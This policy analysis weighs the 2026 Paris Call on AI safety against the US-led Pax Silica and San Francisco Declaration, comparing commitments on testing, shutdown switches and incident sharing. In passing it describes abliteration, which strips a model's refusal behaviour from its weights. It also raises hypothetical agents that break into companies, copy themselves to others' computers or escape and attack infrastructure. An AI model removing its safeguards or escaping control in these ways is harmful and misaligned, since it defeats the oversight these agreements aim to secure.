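The Paris Call is the closest thing so far to the platform that Macron announced at Evian. The signatories promise to set common standards and share what they learn, but they never use the word "platform". They are also not all democracies, since they include Bahrain, where the king appoints the government.

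### Commit, recognize, acknowledge

Nobody can sue a signatory for ignoring the Paris Call, so its verbs are the best guide to what the signatories meant to take on. When signatories "commit" to something, they make a promise that outsiders can later check. When they "recognize" a need, they state an opinion, which a government or company can hold without acting on it. "Acknowledge" is weaker still, since signatories who use it concede only that a problem exists.

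| Who | Verb | Subject | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | "Are committed to" | Establishing a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks | Take part in the work; there is no deadline |
| All | "Agree" | Publishing non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and creating a public repository | Publish, once somebody has designed the format |
| All | "Commit" | Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Comply, where such standards exist |
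| Developers | "Commit" | Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Publish or report them |
| Developers | "Commit" | Ways to shut down a model, including during training and internal use | Build them |
| Developers | "Recognize" | The importance of monitoring, internal attack tests and protected reporting lines | Nothing definite |
| Developers | "Acknowledge" | The risk when people remove a model's safeguards | Nothing |
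| Governments | "Commit" | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Set one up |
| Governments | "Recognize" | The need for laws on who answers for large-scale damage | Nothing |
| All | "Recognize" | The value of common incident categories and timely sharing | Nothing |

Publishing findings in one format, as the signatories promised, would make the results easier to compare than the Hiroshima reports are. Sierra Leone, which also signed, could look up a model in the repository before using it in a ministry. But each signatory decides which findings are sensitive, and results on hacking and biological weapons are the most likely to stay private.

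The commitment to "strict compliance" requires very little of American developers for now, although it sounds like the toughest of all. It is unclear what they would have to comply with. Congress has set no safety standard for frontier models, Britain's AISI can't issue binding rules, and Europe has no harmonised standard that covers these models. The signatories also don't explain whose "national authorities" count when a company in San Francisco sells a model in Oslo.

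Developers promised to support independent evaluators, but qualified the promise twice in the same sentence, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second qualification lets a company that already allows AISI to test its models carry on as before, and arguably does the same for a company that allows no outside testing.

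### A switch, and no rule for using it

The shutdown commitment is the firmest new promise in the Paris Call. It covers training and internal use, so it applies at the stage when the summer's break-ins happened. Developers can meet it with a restriction or a pause instead of a full shutdown.

It applies only to operations "within their control". OpenAI can switch off a model on its own servers, but Mistral can't switch off a copy of an open model that someone has downloaded. No developer could be sure of stopping a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

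Developers also didn't say when they would use the switch, whereas the companies at Seoul had at least tied their promise to stop to a threshold. The signatories in Paris promised only to have the switch, so *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) overstates their promise by saying they committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong.

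The Call's signatories only "acknowledge" the removal of safeguards, probably because of open models. They single out abliteration, a technique in which someone with a copy of a model's weights finds and removes the internal pattern that makes it refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face, which signed, hosts models that users have altered this way. A promise to prevent abliteration might have obliged it to take them down, and might have required Mistral to stop releasing weights. In the sentence on abliteration, the developers also mention preserving the benefits of open models for research and innovation.

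### How much early warning?

Under the third heading, governments, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detailed wording is much weaker. They call rapid alert systems "essential" but only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, reporting serious ones promptly and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

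If the developer of the imagined agent that broke into a payments company in Osaka had signed the Paris Call, it would have needed a way to shut the agent down, which it had. The developer could still have called the US government and left the Japanese government waiting, even though Japan signed too.

An employee who objected to the silence might get more from the Call than the Japanese government would. Governments committed to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, so the employee could contact officials in Tokyo or Ottawa once those channels existed. But protection from being fired depends mainly on the law where the employee works, which for most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic is California.

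Macron described the result more generously. In a French post that Stanciuc quotes, he wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after serious incidents. The signatories promised least on sharing alerts, and at least one person at the meeting had not signed anything.

The official versions also differ slightly. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits that word from the same sentence. Canada may have posted an earlier draft, since its prime minister had signed the Call for Control, which explicitly asks for verification. The omission makes little practical difference, because no version appoints anyone to carry out verification.

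### Who signed

The first press reports have six countries and ten companies, and a later official list has nine of each. Both counts come from government websites:

| | Canada's list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Synthesia, Hugging Face, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
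| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

Canada noted that its list was open and being updated, so the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list is the better guide to which countries had signed. Nine countries had therefore signed by 10 November, and nine companies are on both lists. Nichols and Stanciuc published that day, some hours after the Dutch list appeared, but still gave the earlier figures.

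Sakana AI's absence is harder to interpret. The Tokyo company disappeared from the list without explanation just as Japan joined it. It may have withdrawn, or an official may have deleted it by mistake while adding Japan. The absence of civil society groups is probably less significant, since the Dutch ministry listed only leaders and chief executives.

Canada, France, Japan and Britain have signed the Paris Call, but the other G7 countries (Germany, Italy and the United States) and the EU have not. Germany and the Commission both signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier, so they are unlikely to object to common standards or independent testing in principle. The list is still open, and they may simply not have approved the wording yet. Canada is the only G7 country that has signed both texts.

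Britain's signature is the most interesting of the four because Britain refused to sign France's summit text in 2025. The BBC reported then that Britain had complained the text neglected national security. This time the French text dealt with hacking, weapons and loss of control, and Britain signed without the United States. That is the best evidence so far that British ministers meant what they said in 2025, though their signature in New Delhi still doesn't fit that explanation.

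US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, which suggests that Washington wanted to hear the discussion and perhaps influence it, but neither the United States nor China signed. Among the large American developers, Google and Meta stayed out, and Amazon and xAI are not on the list.

Some companies elsewhere also signed when their governments had not, including Germany's Black Forest Labs and Italy's Domyn. A developer can decide to sign in an afternoon if its chief executive agrees, while a government may need several ministries to approve every sentence.

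### Does it lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Its signatories set no shared limits on risk, and they face no penalty, deadline or inspection. Unlike the Hiroshima framework, the Paris Call has no procedure for removing a company from its list.

A shared limit could be fairly simple. Signatories might agree that nobody releases a model able to break into a hardened company network unaided until an outside team has tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The Finnish government, for example, could then tell whether OpenAI had complied. Currently, two signatories could release models that pose very different dangers and both claim to be complying.

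Other safety groups nevertheless signed the Call. One was LawZero, the organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who, according to Nichols, has been calling for measures of this kind along with Geoffrey Hinton. Another was SaferAI, which assesses how well developers manage risks. Their support suggests that they thought a weak text was better than none.

There is a decent case for that view. The developers made several promises that outsiders can check, and a shutdown mechanism during training is worth having even without a rule on when to use it. Negotiating common limits would have taken much longer, and some signatories might have declined. Members of the promised evaluation framework could also set those limits later.

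The defence is stronger for the companies than for the governments. The nine governments could have set themselves a date for proposing limits without asking any company to accept them in advance. They could have started from the thresholds that companies wrote after Seoul. CeSIA's complaint is fair, and a dated work plan would have answered much of it.

### What a developer's signature is worth when its government stays out

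Some promises can work without the American government's signature. OpenAI is unlikely to build one shutdown mechanism for Norway and another for Texas. If it changes how it trains models because of the Paris Call, people in countries that never signed will benefit too. The same goes for publishing a model's known weaknesses. Governments have often relied on such voluntary cooperation anyway, as AISI did with Claude Mythos Preview.

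Access is different because a developer's own government can take it away, as the US government did to Anthropic's foreign users in June. If that happened again, Anthropic could not support independent evaluation in London or Paris, whatever it had signed. The qualifier "where appropriate" would presumably allow for this.

The sharing of warnings was also tested less than a month after the signing, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The companies had already told Washington, and the news had then reached Britain, a close US intelligence ally. It is not publicly known whether Norway, Finland or Bahrain heard anything in advance.

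The companies broke no promise. They had only recognised the value of timely sharing, nothing in the Paris Call specifies which government a company should tell first, and they may have made the discoveries before 9 November. But the other signatories can't expect the Paris Call to change how companies pass on such news as long as its section on warnings contains no duty to inform them.

The Call is also weaker because some developers, including Google, have not signed it. A bank in Oslo that uses a Google model has none of these promises from its supplier, and companies that pay for outside tests compete with others that may not. Nichols doubts how much the commitments can achieve without the United States and China. The nine governments have some leverage because they buy a lot of software. They could ask every supplier of frontier models to make the same disclosures as the signatories,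 which would give Google a commercial reason to make them even if it never signed.

### The follow-up so far

The Paris signatories set no date for the evaluation framework or the repository, and did not say who would build either. Macron moved more quickly on children. At a summit on childhood he attended the next day, participants committed to guaranteeing that AI tools intended for children are tested beforehand, according to the Élysée. The Paris Call refers to evaluation throughout a model's life but does not specifically require testing before release. AI tools for children may therefore face a clearer testing requirement than frontier models that can break into a company's network.

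The Call for Control came up again at a UN Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded it. Ranne's claim is weak evidence because the Call was an initiative of Finland's own president. According to the Finnish ministry, the summit's main message was that AI development should be human-centric and well governed and that countries should share its benefits more evenly, which falls far short of mandatory tests or a new institution.

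Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 during its presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The Paris Call, which four G7 countries and two leading American laboratories already support, would give Britain a text to start from. But a G20 text would need the consent of both the United States and China.

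## American-led arrangements: trusted partners and Pax Silica

On 15 November 2026, six days after France published the Paris Call, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI in San Francisco. Britain and Japan signed both texts. The San Francisco declaration aims to keep chips, software, ports and power supplies from coming under hostile control. It came from Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The United States has also discussed giving selected allies access to restricted frontier models. Under both arrangements, the United States offers allies technology and protection and asks them to follow American policy in return.

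### A way around the June ban

The trusted partners scheme was a response to the order of 12 June that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. Most of what is known about it comes from anonymous sources. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report from the second day of the Evian summit, relies on three diplomats. One said that representatives of several countries had raised wider access with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner. Another said the trusted partners could be countries or companies.

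If Germany itself were a trusted partner, its cyber agency might decide which German hospitals and utilities could use a model. If only companies qualified, the US government could choose them one at a time, and the German government might have no say.

The scheme's stated purpose was cyber-defence. A Dutch grid operator, for example, could have the model search its control software for flaws and repair them before an attacker found them. Some foreign organisations were already doing this before the ban, when Anthropic had given its Mythos model to organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors including health care, power and water. The scheme would have restored part of the access allies had a week earlier, but the US government would have chosen the users, as Anthropic had done before.

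On the record, a White House official told Reuters only of "an open line of communication with our allies" and a commitment to resolving the security concerns, and did not confirm any scheme. The same day, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that Washington would refuse access. Human Events is a partisan outlet passing on someone else's reporting, but both stories could be true if American officials were refusing access that week while discussing later access.

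### From allied countries to a company whitelist

In late June, Lutnick let a first group of American "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The controls ended a few days later, which removed the most urgent reason for a special scheme for allies.

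The phrase remained in use in Washington, but with a narrower meaning. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that lets companies use the most advanced models before their public release. As the headline suggests, people outside the administration were struggling to understand the programme.

Officials and anonymous sources also disagree about who chooses the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI used to pick early users themselves, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not issue approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since the administration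 had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, and a developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic in June might not treat such a request as optional.

By October, allies still had no published criteria to meet. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the administration had not released its framework for frontier models, and that one unknown was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

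### What American policy says about other countries

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the clearest statement of the administration's approach. It offers American hardware, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It calls on allies to adopt matching export controls, and suggests tariffs and other penalties if their companies sell rivals products that American companies are barred from selling them. The plan also criticises work on AI in the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies for too often producing burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct.

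Trump signed an executive order on AI exports the same day. The order set up a programme in which groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package, from chips to applications, with help from federal lenders. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, has called this programme "the United States' signature AI diplomacy initiative", New India Abroad reports. When the American delegation rejected global governance in New Delhi, it already had this package, which included standards, to promote as an alternative.

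The administration changed its position on domestic testing more than it changed its diplomacy. On 2 June 2026, less than two weeks before Evian, Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and cybersecurity, according to the consultancy FGS Global (2026). American officials then built on that order by negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). By the end of July they were close to a final framework for evaluating models before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) adds that it was unclear how the reviews would work, which models counted as frontier models, and whether the framework was really voluntary. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

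The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, now has something like the pre-release review that the smaller group at Bletchley proposed in 2023. But an allied government that wanted to align its own tests with the American ones could not read the document. Publishing even the definition of a frontier model would give Britain or Japan something to compare with their own rules.

### What Pax Silica's members have signed

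Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists 25 signatories by August. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* lists nine members at the start, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. That figure probably includes participants as well as signatories, because the Netherlands did not announce it was joining until June.

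The Lithuanian government's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* is about two pages long. The members want to reduce "excessive dependencies", build trusted networks and data centres, and work together on every layer of the technology, from minerals to "frontier foundation models". They also say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The Evian scheme, which came six months later, also uses the phrase "trusted partners". The declaration contains no test, threshold or duty for developers.

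A second text followed at a summit in Washington in late June. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), nearly three dozen countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The wording is softer in a copy posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, where the signatories "express our desire" for an approach that promotes innovation and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". A government with strict AI rules could sign the declaration and argue that its rules promote innovation by building trust in the technology.

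The EU and several of its members, including Germany and Greece, joined Pax Silica that week. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, reports that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", while the European Commission stressed that the declaration was political and not legally binding. Tao writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that has reason to emphasise European doubts, but the article credits both points to Euronews.

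Canada is missing too. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the exclusion of Canada and Mexico among the common criticisms of the group, and Elcano records Canada only as a guest. Two of the G7 members that have worked hardest for common AI rules are therefore outside the main American forum on AI.

### Ten signatures in San Francisco

The November text is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's announcement lists ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported nine on the evening of the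 signing, which was probably an early count.

More may have signed since. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which also draws on the Financial Times, reported on 16 November that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign that week. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still puts the number at ten, but its dateline is 17 November, so it may predate any new signatures.

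The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to the State Department announcement reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technology includes software, materials, know-how and manufacturing equipment that could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The department now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.

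They also proposed five working groups:

- pro-innovation policy;
- adoption of AI in important industries;
- cooperation across the supply chain;
- secure hubs for trade and manufacturing;
- security and resilience.

A frontier model's weights would fit the description of sensitive technology, but a developer in London or Tokyo could not learn from the summary whether to encrypt them, who may copy them or who will check. The State Department says the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline", which seems to mean a shared description of what needs protecting. Each government will enforce its own laws. The signatories agreed no common list of controlled goods or binding export limits, 凤凰网 reports, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) also found no immediate trade restrictions.

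The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama and worth up to $50 million, but the public listing gave the programme's total funding as zero. Bureaucracy Times is a little-known site, but it acknowledges that gaps in the public record do not prove the money is missing.

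### A separate channel to Beijing

The San Francisco Declaration's passages on economic coercion and unfair trade practices almost certainly refer to China, though the declaration does not name it. According to 凤凰网, China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive" small groups.

Meanwhile, Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and Washington announced a channel for AI incidents. It isn't clear what Washington told its allies beforehand, or whether it will share what it learns with them.

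The United States and China have good reasons to talk alone. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would need to hear quickly that nobody had ordered the attack, and they would not want nine other governments on the call. But Japan would need the same call if the target were in Osaka. An ally could reasonably ask for at least the incident channel that China has.

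### Two bargains compared

The San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Call start from almost the same premise. The State Department argues that no country can secure the foundations of advanced AI alone. In the Dutch foreign ministry's version of the Paris Call, the signatories write that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". But the San Francisco signatories want partners to guard the technology together, while the Paris signatories want everyone who builds or uses it to work under a common framework.

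Suppose an American developer finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids. The two approaches would handle it roughly as follows:

| | Access in return for alignment | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer shows the model to American officials, who apply their own framework | Testers apply a published test that members have agreed |
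| Who can use it | Companies or countries that Washington trusts | Any lawful customer, once the model has the required safeguards |
| What an ally contributes | It protects chips, software and ports, and keeps regulation light | It applies the same test to its own developers |
| If someone finds a way past the safeguards | Washington decides whether to cut off foreign users | Members use an agreed scale to judge how serious it is |
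| Whom the rules bind | Mainly the ally | The ally and the United States |

No existing arrangement fits the description in the right-hand column. The EU's AI Act binds American companies that sell in Europe, but Europeans wrote it alone, and it does not limit the US government. The left-hand column is closer to current practice, but it makes American policy look more orderly than it is, because nobody outside the administration can be sure how the framework works.

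A Dutch grid operator might well prefer early access to a model over an international standard for testing it. A shared test would show how dangerous the model was, but would not oblige anyone to let the operator use it. If hackers were about to get a similar model, six weeks of early access would help the operator more than a sound standard would.

### The case for moving without everyone

According to Brussels Report (2026), Helberg told the Financial Times that "there's no grouping that's purpose-built to manage the AI economy" and presented Pax Silica as better suited to the job than the G7 or G20. He has a point about the G7, where members can veto decisions. In Pax Silica, ten governments signed a declaration in November without waiting for more than a dozen other members, which can sign when they are ready.

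The group has also grown quickly, from seven signatories to 25 in eight months. The Council of Europe's treaty received one ratification in its first two years, but Pax Silica is easier to join because its declarations require little of signatories and need no parliamentary approval. The group still gives officials from 25 governments a reason to meet, and the proposed working groups could develop into something more demanding.

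The security argument is stronger. A government can guard a chip factory or inspect a cargo, and supply chains have a few bottlenecks where such measures work well. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Limiting frontier models to a few trusted users also leaves thieves fewer places to steal them from. An open standards process would have to include some governments that Washington doesn't trust with the details.

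Helberg also argues that the "digital sovereignty" of the UN's Global Digital Compact, which he contrasts with "innovation sovereignty", would waste money by leading countries to invest in duplicate systems. He is probably right that 25 national frontier models would be a waste, but countries pay for duplicates when they fear losing access to the originals, and the June order made several governments fear that.

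### Access that can end in an evening

At an earlier Pax Silica signing, Helberg promised to "say no to weaponized dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. He was talking about overconcentrated supply chains, but allied governments can make the same complaint about relying on American models.

Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel were founding signatories in December, but the June order cut off their citizens along with everyone else's. The founding declaration did not protect them because it promised only to "endeavor" to provide access, which left the provider free to stop. If the Dutch grid operator had been halfway through its search at the time, it would have been left with a list of unrepaired flaws and no model to help fix them.

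American officials could point out that the ban lasted 18 days and concerned a specific weakness in the safeguards. They could also point out that a shared standard would not have prevented it, since governments nearly always keep a national security exemption, as they did in the Council of Europe treaty. But a shared standard could still help allies prepare for a shutdown by setting out the criteria for one.

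Europe has more bargaining power than its complaints suggest, because the United States needs ASML's machines and German precision engineering. Elcano argues that Europe bargains less well because it lacks a coherent semiconductor policy. According to 凤凰网, some EU governments also worry that the San Francisco rules are broad enough to limit their freedom to regulate technology. They could ask for firmer terms on access before agreeing to the protections Washington wants.

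Those terms need not be a treaty. Washington could publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner and promise a few days' notice before it withdraws a model, except in an emergency. It could also let hospitals and utilities finish defensive work under supervision. Pax Silica's proposed working group on security and resilience would be an obvious place to negotiate these commitments, and the other nine signatories could make them their first request.
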